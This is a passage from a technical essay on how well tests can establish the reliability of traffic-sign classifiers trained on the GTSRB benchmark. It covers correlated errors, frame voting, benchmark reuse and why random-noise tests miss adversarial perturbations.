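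The limits are much weaker for a single class. The 750 test images of "speed limit 50" show 25 different signs, so a perfect score on them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. The 60 images of "speed limit 20" show only two signs, which raises the limit to 78% by the exact formula. A perfect score on one class therefore provides very little evidence about the risk of a particular dangerous confusion.

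### Thirty images of one sign

Counting images is too optimistic, and counting signs may be too pessimistic, since a classifier can misread a distant, blurred view of a sign and get the next one right. Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If the data come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

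The 30 images of a sign count as 30 images when ρ = 0 and as one when ρ = 1. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that the classifier misreads a second image of a sign if it has misread the first.

With m = 30 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is 12,630 / 15.5, or about 815 images. The table shows how different values of ρ would affect the winning committee's score of 99.46% and the limit for a classifier that made no errors.

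| Assumed ρ | Effective number of images | 95% interval around 99.46% | Limit on failure rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | ±0.13 points | 0.024% |
| 0.1 | 3,238 | ±0.25 points | 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 1,302 | ±0.40 points | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 815 | ±0.50 points | 0.37% |
| 1 | 421 | ±0.70 points | 0.71% |

The intervals come from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is rough when errors are this rare. At ρ = 1, it puts the top of the range above 100%. Wilson's formula, which handles rare errors better, gives a range of about 98.7% to 99.8% at ρ = 0.5.

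A realistic value of ρ is above zero, because the overexposed priority-road sign alone caused at least 11 of the committee's 68 errors. If the errors had fallen independently on the 421 signs, the chance of any sign getting four or more would have been about 1%.

If every error outside the overexposed sign fell on a different sign, ρ would be between 0.05 and 0.1. For ρ to be 0.5, all 68 errors would have to come from four or five signs, each with about as many errors as the overexposed one. The real value is probably between these extremes. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute some of the committee's other errors to reflections and graffiti, and graffiti at least stays on a sign for the whole approach, so it could cause several errors on the same sign.

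A classifier may also fail on several nearby signs for the same reason. The organisers filmed all the signs with one camera in about ten hours of daytime driving, so signs along the same stretch of road share the same weather and low sun. The formula with m = 30 ignores this, so even 421 may be too high a count.

### Did the committee really beat the best human?

McNemar's test gave the committee's lead of about 30 images a p-value of 0.014, which is only valid if the images are independent.

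The published p-value of 0.014 implies that only the committee was right on roughly 90 images and only the person on roughly 60, about 150 in total. If the two were equally good and the images independent, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of about √150, or 12. The difference of 30 is about 2.5 standard deviations, which gives the published p-value.

The person made no mistakes on priority-road signs, so all 11 errors on the overexposed sign count against the committee. Treating them as one event rather than 11 adds 11² = 121 to the variance instead of 11, which raises the standard deviation to about 16 and the p-value to about 0.06. If the committee misread 15 of the sign's images, the p-value is about 0.11. This correction covers only that sign. If the differences between the person and the committee had a correlation of 0.1 across all signs, the p-value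 would be about 0.2, and at a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 0.5.

The committee won despite getting this sign wrong, but the sign still weakens the case for the committee because it shows how much the result depends on the route. Without this sign, the committee would have led by at least 41 images. Two more signs like it would have reduced the lead to about 8.

The committee may well be slightly better than this person on images of this kind, but the test is weak evidence for it. Larger differences are more reliable. The best individual made about 114 fewer errors than the multi-scale network, a lead that would still be clear at a correlation of 0.1 but doubtful at 0.5. The organisers could settle the question by repeating the comparison with whole signs as the units.

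### Voting over several frames

A car sees each sign in many frames, so it does not have to rely on one image. If the committee misreads 0.54% of images and its errors are independent, the chance that it misreads all three of three given frames is 0.0054³, or about 1.6 in ten million. A majority vote over the three frames gives the wrong answer only if the committee misreads at least two of them in the same way, which would happen for at most about one sign in 11,500.

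But frames of one badly lit sign fail together. At an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, the chance that two given frames are both wrong is 0.27%, about 93 times the chance if errors were independent. If the wrong answers agree, a vote over three frames could at best halve the error rate.

Engineers found the same problem in flight-control software. One way to guard against programming errors is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among the outputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

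Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one reason why software versions don't fail independently, even when the teams that write them never talk to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the next version is more likely to fail too. Failures on frames of the same sign are even less independent, because a single classifier processes all the frames and the sign's difficulty barely changes from one to the next.

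Testing may not reveal that two versions of a program tend to fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually did so once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

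#### What voting achieves on GTSRB

Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured the effect of voting on GTSRB in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They used the 1,307 tracks of the training set, because the official test images are shuffled, and made their own split, keeping all images of a track in the same part. They then added simulated rain, darkness, haze, dirt, motion blur and other defects. Each copy of a track got one realistic combination, based on German weather records and street locations, and most defects stayed the same throughout the track.

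On series of ten frames, the classifier misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over all frames so far, with the latest frame deciding ties, lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. Part of the drop by the tenth frame comes from the sign getting larger as the car approaches, which reduces errors even without voting. Comparing the averages is fairer and shows a reduction of about 29%.

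That is useful, but the result would have been far better if the errors had been independent. With an error rate of 7.89% per frame, a vote over ten frames with independent errors would be wrong at most about 0.03% of the time. The measured error rate was 3.69%, more than 100 times as high.

The researchers also tested ways to estimate the chance that the vote is wrong. A separate decision tree estimated the classifier's uncertainty on each frame from conditions such as rain and darkness. Multiplying these estimates, so that two frames with 5% uncertainty each give 0.25%, is correct only if the errors are independent. The table compares multiplication with three alternatives. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and overconfidence is the part of that score that comes from understating the error rate. Lower is better for both.

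| How to combine the uncertainties | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Use a second decision tree that considers the whole series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Taking the highest value is safe but assigns high uncertainty to many correct answers. The second tree did best. Besides the image conditions, it used the length of the series, the number of different answers, the number of frames whose answer matched the vote, and the certainty of those matching answers. For 65.9% of cases, it put the chance of an error at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

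The data behind this guarantee came from only 392 physical signs, with 28 simulated versions of each. If the researchers counted every frame as a separate sample, as their description suggests, the stated confidence is too high for the same reason as in McNemar's test.

*Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result. The system uses the latest two or three frames. A network produces class probabilities for each frame, and a second classifier, trained on such outputs, makes the final decision. The best second classifier was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar cases in its training data and assigns their class.

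| Network | Single frames | Majority vote, two or three frames | Nearest-neighbour method, two or three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.07% | 97.37% | 100% |
| InceptionV3 | 98.03% | 100% | 100% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.35% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers obtained the 100% scores after merging the 43 classes into eight broad categories based on shape, colour and content. Most mix-ups between speed limits, which are among the most dangerous errors, therefore don't count as errors. Several older methods also reached 100% on single frames in this easier task. The scores for several frames appear to count tracks rather than images, since each corresponds to a whole number of the 419 test tracks (97.37% is 408 out of 419). By the rule of three, 419 successes out of 419 put an upper limit of about 0.72% on the failure rate.

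More frames do not always help. In a test with Belgian signs, the network assigned 99.9% confidence to the right answer for two images of a diamond-shaped sign, but classified a third, blurred image from another angle as a stop sign. One of the second classifiers then output "stop" for the three images together. A simple majority vote would have given the right answer.

Some faults affect every frame. Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* that a failing camera can spoil the frames that later driving tasks depend on. A crack in the lens will also affect the next frame, so voting across frames cannot remove it.

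### Reused tests, wrong labels and leaked tracks

The calculations so far assume that the test images are new to the classifier and its developers, and that the labels are right. Neither assumption is fully true of a public benchmark more than ten years old.

#### Reusing the test set

The organisers' website was meant to help researchers improve their methods. According to Stallkamp and colleagues, it immediately gave participants their score, a confusion matrix and a list of every test image their method had misclassified. Participants could keep their results private until they had a publication to go with them. The GTSRB leaderboard shows nine results, but not how many attempts came before them.

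As in the online stage of 2011, picking the best of many attempts inflates the score. If 20 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 99.5%, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of them will score about 99.69% on average, and its lead over the others will be due entirely to chance. For comparison, the top two entries on the leaderboard are 0.25 points apart, a difference of 32 images, which is about as many as one sign contributes.

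The same can happen within a single study. Atif and colleagues trained MobileNet-v2 with six different learning rates, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. The 99.35% in the table above is the best of the six results, and the other five were between 93.38% and 96.83%. If the researchers chose the learning rate by its score on the test images, 99.35% probably overestimates the model's accuracy on new signs.

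The GTSRB organisers provided a validation set for such choices and separated it from the rest of the training data by track. Researchers who make all their decisions on it and use the test set only once avoid the problem. Readers of a paper usually cannot check whether the researchers did this.

#### Wrong labels

Stallkamp and colleagues found that inaccurate annotation caused two of the committee's errors by leaving the sign off-centre in the crop. Two faulty images hardly matter when a classifier makes 68 errors, but they would be almost a fifth of the total if it made only 11.

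A wrong class label would distort the score more. If an annotator had assigned the wrong class to a whole track, a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on 30 images and score 99.76%, while a classifier that made the same mistake as the annotator would get credit for all 30. The published error analysis shows no sign of such a track, but above about 99.8%, checking the remaining errors by hand is more informative than comparing scores.

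#### Tracks on both sides of the split

The official split keeps all the images in a track together, in either the training set or the test set, but many researchers make their own splits, for example to get a validation set. Shuffling all the images and setting some aside, the obvious method, works badly because each track has 30 images of the same physical sign. If a random quarter of the images is used for testing, each test image will have about 22 other images of the same sign in the training set. The chance that it has none is 0.25^29, which is effectively zero.

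The rule of three then gives no limit on the failure rate for new signs, however many images the test contains. The mistake is easy to avoid because the released training images are grouped by track.

### How much testing would be enough?

Even with independent signs, correct labels and no reuse of the test set, a test on n signs cannot show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the most critical systems, the required n is too large to be feasible.

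The classic example is civil aviation, where critical flight systems are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it would leave about a 10% chance that a given system causes at least one such failure.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every ten billion hours. That is more than 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A reliable estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

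Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. They asked what somebody with no prior knowledge of a system should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the test would need to have already run for a billion. Strong prior evidence could shorten the test, but then most of the confidence would come from that evidence rather than from the test.

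Testing is more feasible for traffic signs. To show that its complete system makes at most one dangerous, uncorrected error per million signs, a manufacturer would, by the rule of three, have to test it on three million independent signs without such an error. That is about 7,000 times as many signs as in the GTSRB test set. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. The organisers filmed 2,416 signs in ten hours, and at that rate one car would need about 17 months of non-stop driving to film three million. A fleet of 100 cars would need a little over five days, although somebody would also have to check all the readings. To show a rate of at most one error per billion signs, the same fleet would have to drive for about 14 years.

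The test also has to start again when the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network can make it misclassify signs it previously classified correctly, so old test results are weak evidence about the new version's failure rate.

Correlated failures make road tests harder to interpret, too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous car that makes several mistakes in a row because driving conditions suddenly change. They calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor can justify when the trials might not be independent. Assuming independence sometimes did no harm, but in other cases a test with no failures justified less confidence than a test with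 a few. This may be because a long run of successes can come from a single stretch of easy conditions, whereas scattered failures are evidence that the trials were independent.

Simulation can provide far more trials than driving. Revisiting their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. They also argued that the limit on what testing can show varies with the system and the budget rather than being fixed. They still considered their basic message valid, because the main doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. For sign recognition, a billion simulated images would prove little about performance on real roads if the classifier responded differently to simulated fog than to real fog.

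## Why random noise tests miss small harmful changes

A computer can produce test images far faster than a car can film them. The simplest method is to add random noise to the pixels of a photograph that the classifier gets right and check whether the answer changes. Even if the classifier answers "stop" for 2,000 noisy copies of a stop sign, some small change could still make it answer "speed limit 80", because an image can be very close to a decision boundary and still keep its label under much larger random changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain why in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* and test their explanation on several image collections, including GTSRB.

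### Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the harmful one

Suppose an image lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. The smallest harmful change goes straight towards the boundary and has length ε. A tester who does not know this direction draws perturbations at random from a ball of radius δ, which contains all changes with a Euclidean norm of up to δ. If δ is at least ε and the input dimension is n, the chance that one such perturbation crosses the boundary is at most

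½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The expression in brackets is less than one, so a large exponent makes the result tiny. The table shows the limit for random perturbations ten times as large as the smallest harmful change (δ = 10ε).

| Input dimension | Example | Chance of crossing, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A point in ordinary space | 49% |
| 784 | Grey image, 28 × 28 pixels | 1% |
| 2,700 | Colour image, 30 × 30 pixels | 6 in ten million |
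| 3,072 | Colour image, 32 × 32 pixels | 1 in ten million |

Only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to a flat decision boundary can move an image closer to it. Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average each of its n components accounts for 1/n of its squared length. The part that points in any given direction is therefore typically about 1/√n of the total length.

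For n = 2,700, that is 1/52. A random perturbation of length 10ε typically moves the image only about 0.19ε towards or away from the boundary. Crossing it would take a movement more than five times as large. A typical random direction is about 89° from the harmful one, and a perturbation of this length crosses only if the angle is below about 84°. In three dimensions, 43% of the perturbations in the ball cross, compared with only about one in ten million in 2,700 dimensions, which is below the formula's upper bound.

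The argument does not depend on drawing the noise from a ball. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so almost every perturbation drawn from it has nearly the full length δ. Gaussian noise, which draws the change to each colour value from a bell curve, also has an almost constant length, so it behaves in much the same way.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how far an input must move in a random direction to reach a decision boundary. If the boundary curves little, this distance is roughly √n times the shortest distance to the boundary, where n is the number of input dimensions. They also studied the smallest harmful change that combines only m randomly chosen directions. Its length should be about √(n/m) times the shortest distance.

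Tests on four networks, with 1,000 random images for each, supported this prediction. The average length of the harmful changes found was within 10% of the predicted value, even when the number of random directions searched (m) was only 1% of the number of values in the image (n). A 30 × 30 colour image has 2,700 values, so a search restricted to 27 random directions would find a harmful change only about ten times as large as the smallest one. Plain noise of that size would almost never be harmful, so most of the advantage over noise comes from searching rather than from knowing the right direction in advance.

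### Two meanings of "stable"

Sutton and colleagues distinguish two properties that people easily confuse:

- A classifier is *deterministically stable* at an image, up to a given size, if no perturbation of that size or smaller changes the answer.
- It is *probabilistically stable* if a random perturbation of that size leaves the answer unchanged with at least a stated probability.

An image can keep its label under almost all random noise and still lose it to a small change in a particular direction. Suppose an image with 2,700 values is at distance 1 from a flat decision boundary. Random noise of size 10 leaves the label unchanged in more than 99.9999% of trials, but a change of size 1.01 straight toward the boundary alters it.

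The kind of stability that matters depends on what disturbs the image. The fine grain that a camera sensor adds in poor light is close to random noise, so a random noise test is a reasonable check. An attacker picks the worst change available, so only deterministic stability protects against an attack. Dirt, shadow and glare aren't malicious, but they aren't random either. They change many neighbouring pixels together, and these changes are not guaranteed to be nearly perpendicular to the harmful direction. Passing a random noise test is therefore also weak evidence that a model can handle them.

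Three of the six researchers, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, later reviewed the wider theory in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. They conclude that stress-testing an AI system with purely random attacks is not enough.

Verifying deterministic stability is much harder. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) showed that for a large family of tasks, computing and verifying a network that is both accurate and stable is extremely difficult, if possible at all. According to the survey, its examples include pairs of perfectly accurate networks with almost the same weights, only one of which is stable, so an accuracy test could not tell them apart.

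### A model in which all of this happens at once

The flat-boundary result is about a single image near a boundary. To show that this can be normal, Sutton and colleagues describe an artificial problem with two classes. The images of each class are random points in a ball of radius 1. The centres of the two balls are 2ε apart, so the balls overlap heavily if ε is small. The classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres.

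This classifier would be little better than guessing in three dimensions, but it is excellent in high dimensions. Nearly all of a ball's volume then lies close to any given plane through its centre, because each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√n. Almost every image is therefore on the correct side of the boundary but only about ε away from it, which leaves it open to a small harmful change.

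For points spread evenly through the balls, the researchers proved three statements that hold together:

- The accuracy is at least 1 − ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
- The share of images that some perturbation of size δ would cause the classifier to mislabel is at least 1 − ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2).
- The chance that a random perturbation of size up to δ makes the classifier mislabel a random image is at most (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

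The table applies these formulas to ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2.

| Input dimension | Accuracy, at least | Images with a harmful change of size 0.2, at least | Random failures at size 0.2, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 3.1% |
| 2,700 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 0.008% |

Harmful changes are also easy to compute in the two-ball model. The *gradient* of the classifier's error measure shows how much the error would grow if each input value increased slightly. In this model, a step along the gradient is the shortest route to the boundary. At n = 2,700, a change that pushes one image 0.2 past the boundary also pushes practically every other image of that class across.

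#### What happens without a margin

The researchers then changed the model to see what makes the weakness hard to detect. They replaced the balls with two half-balls whose parallel flat faces are 2ε apart. The classes no longer overlap, so the classifier makes no errors. If the width of the gap stays fixed, random failures again become vanishingly rare as n grows.

If the gap is zero, random failures remain common in any number of dimensions, n. The typical image is then only about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random perturbation of size 1 moves it about the same distance towards or away from the boundary. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so about a quarter of such perturbations change the label, whether n is a thousand or a million.

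A classifier with a wider margin withstands every change smaller than that margin, but the margin can also hide a weakness from random tests. Above that size, there is a range in which harmful changes exist but random noise hardly ever produces them. With noise of size δ on an input with n dimensions, a random test mainly detects boundaries within a few multiples of δ/√n of the input.

#### Does the model fit real images?

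Real boundaries are not flat, and Sutton and colleagues also proved versions of their results for curved ones, which they describe as a plane with hills and valleys. The part of the formula that makes random failures rare in high dimensions applies only if no slope is steeper than 45°. For steeper boundaries, the result gives only an upper limit on how many images are close enough to be pushed across.

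A more serious doubt is that photographs of traffic signs are not evenly spread. They fill only a minute part of the space of all possible images, most of which look like television static. The formulas for the two balls still hold for unevenly spread points, but the small terms grow by a factor A, which measures how much denser the densest part of a class is than an even spread.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured this concentration in real image classes and found that the region a class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. If so, A may grow exponentially too, which could cancel the small terms and leave the formulas without a useful prediction. The researchers still found harmful changes easy to construct and consider the cause an open question.

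This objection does not apply to the flat-boundary result, because that result concerns a single image and does not depend on how other images are distributed. It is therefore the better guide to what a random test can find. The two-ball model is best read as an illustration of how a classifier can be accurate and still vulnerable to small changes.

### The experiment with German traffic signs

For the GTSRB experiment, Sutton and colleagues chose six classes that look clearly different, expecting them to be harder to attack. They scaled the images to 30 × 30 pixels with three colour channels, giving 2,700 values between 0 and 1. They reported on five pairs of classes and trained a separate convolutional network to tell apart the two signs in each pair.

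They then tested every correctly classified image in two steps:

1. **Search.** They computed the gradient at the image and moved along it in small, equal steps, up to a Euclidean norm of 5. The smallest step that changed the answer gave the recorded size ε. If one existed, the image counted as susceptible.
2. **Random noise.** They added 2,000 random perturbations to each susceptible image, drawn from a ball with the same radius as the change found, and repeated this with balls 2, 5 and 10 times as large. An image counted as a random failure if even one of the 2,000 changed the answer.

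The table gives the results for the test images. The random failures are shares of the susceptible images.

| Pair of signs | Accuracy | Susceptible | Average ε | Random failures at ε | At 2ε | At 5ε | At 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 / end of lorry overtaking ban | 98.51% | 94.70% | 1.95 | 0% | 0% | 32.80% | 62.40% |
| End of lorry overtaking ban / keep right | 97.63% | 32.98% | 0.24 | 1.84% | 2.76% | 3.23% | 10.60% |
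| Keep right / turn right ahead | 99.28% | 66.14% | 0.67 | 0% | 0.36% | 5.10% | 36.07% |
| Turn right ahead / road work | 98.14% | 77.00% | 1.61 | 0% | 0.19% | 23.63% | 81.85% |
| Road work / general caution | 100% | 89.35% | 0.83 | 0% | 0.41% | 3.01% | 31.64% |

The median accuracy was 98.51% and the median susceptibility was 77.00%. The median failure rate under random noise was 0.36% when the noise was twice the size of the harmful change found, 5.1% at five times the size and 36.07% at ten times. These medians come from different pairs, so they do not describe any single network.

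The last pair, road work and general caution, are both red-rimmed triangles, and the network made no errors telling them apart on the test images. Yet the search found a harmful change for almost nine in ten of those images. Random perturbations twice as large caused errors on only about one in 240 of these susceptible images, even with 2,000 tries per image. A tester who saw only the accuracy and the noise test results would have considered this classifier close to perfect.

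Some of the harmful changes were visible. For this pair, the largest change to any one colour value averaged 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may show up as a faint mark. For the first pair in the table, it averaged 0.31. The search limit of 5 is also generous, so "susceptible" covers some rather obvious changes as well as subtle ones.

The accuracies may also be too high, because the researchers evidently divided the data themselves and could have put images from the same track in both the training and test sets. The percentages do not fit the official test set, which has 870 images of road work and general caution signs combined. Overlap between the sets would not affect the comparison between searching and random noise, because both used the same images and networks.

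The difference was even larger for two ready-made networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image had 150,528 values. The search found harmful changes for 94.2% of the images with one network and 97.07% with the other. Random perturbations ten times as large caused failures in 2.5% and 1.4% of the susceptible images, and smaller ones caused almost none. This fits the theory's prediction that random tests become less effective as the input dimension grows. But these networks also differed from the small GTSRB ones in design, training and number of classes, so the dimension may not be the only reason.

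### Why the formula is a poor forecast

For n = 2,700 and δ = 10ε, the flat-boundary formula predicts that at most about 6 in ten million random perturbations will cause a failure. At that rate, 2,000 draws per image should have exposed at most about one susceptible image in 800, but the median result was more than one in three.

A result of 36% would require each draw to have about a 1 in 4,500 chance of failing, if the chance were the same for every image. That is around 350 times what the formula allows. The researchers used the same 2,000 random directions for every image, so the results for different images are less independent, but bad luck with the directions cannot plausibly explain such a large difference in all five pairs.

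One explanation is that the recorded ε was too large. The search followed only the gradient at the original image, and the boundary may be closer in another direction. The recorded ε is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

The second pair in the table proves that this happened, because random perturbations no larger than ε changed the answer in 1.84% of its susceptible images. This would be impossible if ε were the distance to the nearest boundary, since no smaller change can cross it.

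A modest error in ε changes the forecast greatly. If the true distance were two thirds of the recorded one, the noise would be about 15 times as large as the smallest harmful change. In 2,700 dimensions, around one draw in 4,500 would then cross a flat boundary, which is the rate the median result requires.

The results at the other noise levels fit this explanation if the size of the error varies from image to image. If the boundary is flat, 2,000 draws will probably find a failure once the noise is about 15 times the true distance. The median results would then mean that the true distance was less than about 65% of the recorded distance for 36% of susceptible images, less than a third for 5%, and less than an eighth for 0.4%. Errors of this size are plausible for a search that tries only one direction per image.

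The other explanation is that the boundary curves around the image, giving random perturbations more places to cross it than a flat boundary would. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the boundaries of three networks and found little curvature, except where the boundaries between different classes met. That suggests inaccurate distances were the larger problem, but they studied different networks, and the GTSRB experiment cannot separate the two effects. If the experiment were repeated with a stronger search, any remaining excess of random failures would point to curvature.

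A tester therefore cannot use the formula to predict how many random failures to expect from a given classifier, because it requires the true distance to the boundary, which the tester does not know. The qualitative finding still holds. In every pair, a simple search along one direction found harmful changes in a third or more of the images, while 2,000 random perturbations of twice the size found them in fewer than 3% of those same images.

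### What larger noise can reveal

Random tests become informative if the noise is large enough. With a flat boundary and 2,700 values, about 1% of random perturbations of size 22ε cross the boundary. The size needed grows with √n, so it is about 167ε for the ImageNet networks with 150,528 values. Random testing needs exponentially many samples only if the noise stays at a fixed multiple of ε as the dimension grows.

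Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relationship to estimate margins. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image and measured μ, the share of noisy copies that the classifier got wrong. For a flat boundary, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

distance = σ × z(μ)

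where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An error rate of 1% in this noise implies an error at a distance of only 0.23, which is 24 times closer.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that a multi-step search could find for images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "aeroplane". Most images were close to the predicted line. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as would be expected from how often the same networks fail in noise.

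This finding is compatible with the claim that noise tests miss such weaknesses, because the two studies used noise differently. Sutton and colleagues checked whether any of 2,000 moderate-sized perturbations would cause a failure, but the margin can be small even if none does. Ford and colleagues used enough noise to produce a measurable failure rate, then used that rate to estimate the margin.

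In the CIFAR-10 part of their experiment, Sutton and colleagues used a gradient search to find a harmful change of size 1.94 for a picture of a cat. Of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as large, 83 made the network answer "aeroplane". Putting this failure rate of 4.15% into the formula gives a distance to the boundary of about 0.6. If the boundary is roughly flat there, the gradient search overestimated this distance by a factor of three, and the count of random failures gives the better estimate.

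The estimated distance to the nearest error can also be far too high, because it is based on the most visible kind of error and another kind can be much closer. For a picture of a panda, Ford and colleagues found that 0.1% of noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle", which implied an error at distance 0.246. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But a search that allowed any wrong label found one at only 0.024, where the picture was labeled "indri", a kind of lemur.

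For road work against general caution, the necessary noise is 22 times the average ε, a change of about 18, or around 0.35 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A sign under that much noise is hard for people to recognise too, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. The noise also pushes many values below 0 or above 1, which no camera image can contain. In the cat example, the researchers gave the network these out-of-range values unchanged and clipped them only to print the picture.

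Another way to find rare failures is to guide the sampling. *Multi-level splitting*, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies to neural networks, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester draws random perturbations, keeps those that bring the classifier closest to a wrong answer, and draws new ones in their neighbourhood. Repeating this moves the samples step by step towards failure. The final probability is the product of the shares that passed each step:

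P(failure) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

A failure that happens once in ten million draws could be split into seven steps, each with a chance of 1 in 10, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each one. The method needs the classifier's scores as well as its answers, because it has to measure how close each sample came to causing a failure. It gives an estimate rather than a proof, and it can miss a small failure region if no gradual path leads there.

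Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism to methods that use random noise to certify classifiers, such as randomized smoothing. However, the criticism does not apply directly to randomized smoothing, because that method certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input rather than the original classifier.

### Training with noise

If noise tests miss most harmful changes, training on noisy images may not protect the network against them either. Each time an image is used in training, it is given different random noise. Almost none of these noisy copies move far in the harmful direction, so training on them does little to move the decision boundary away from the original image.

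Sutton and colleagues tried this on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but not on GTSRB. During training, they shifted every colour value by a random amount between −a and a, then tested the networks on clean images. The table shows averages over the nine pairs, calculated from the published test results.

| Largest shift during training (a) | Accuracy | Susceptible | Average size of the change found |
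|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

The strongest noise reduced accuracy by nine percentage points and left the average susceptibility almost unchanged. Noise drawn from a ball had much the same effect. At its highest setting, accuracy was 84.7% and susceptibility was 90.7%. Susceptibility fell for a few pairs. For ships against trucks, the share of susceptible images fell from 78.0% to 61.9%, but accuracy also fell from 95.8% to 74.6%.

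The harmful changes were slightly larger on average after training with the strongest noise. The researchers warn that this may be an illusion, because they searched only around images that the network classified correctly. A less accurate network misclassifies more of the borderline images, which have the smallest margins, and leaving those images out raises the average even if no boundary has moved.

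Other experiments with noise have had better results. Ford and colleagues also trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and found that this increased both the amount of noise the networks could tolerate and the average distance to the nearest error. The results may differ partly because the teams measured different things. If the distance to the nearest error doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, a search that allows changes of up to 5 will still count the image as susceptible.

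The training procedures also differed. Ford and colleagues picked a new noise strength for each image, from zero to a maximum, so their networks also trained on nearly clean images. Sutton and colleagues used noise that, in high dimensions, has almost the same total size every time, so their networks trained on heavily disturbed images and then had to classify clean ones. This may explain part of the lost accuracy.

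Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report a much larger benefit. They designed an artificial visual task in which they knew the correct boundary and could approximate training on unlimited data. Restricting the search to images that could occur in the task reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the correct boundary, where people would also find the images difficult. This result shows what noise training can achieve under ideal conditions, but it may not apply to GTSRB because no road sign dataset offers unlimited examples.

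Sutton and colleagues conclude that removing adversarial examples requires *adversarial training*, which searches for a harmful change to each training image and teaches the network the right answer for the altered image. This takes far more computing because the search has to be repeated as the network changes. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the nearest errors farther from the images than training with noise did, but that networks trained with noise tolerated noise better.

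## Does a larger input make a classifier less robust?

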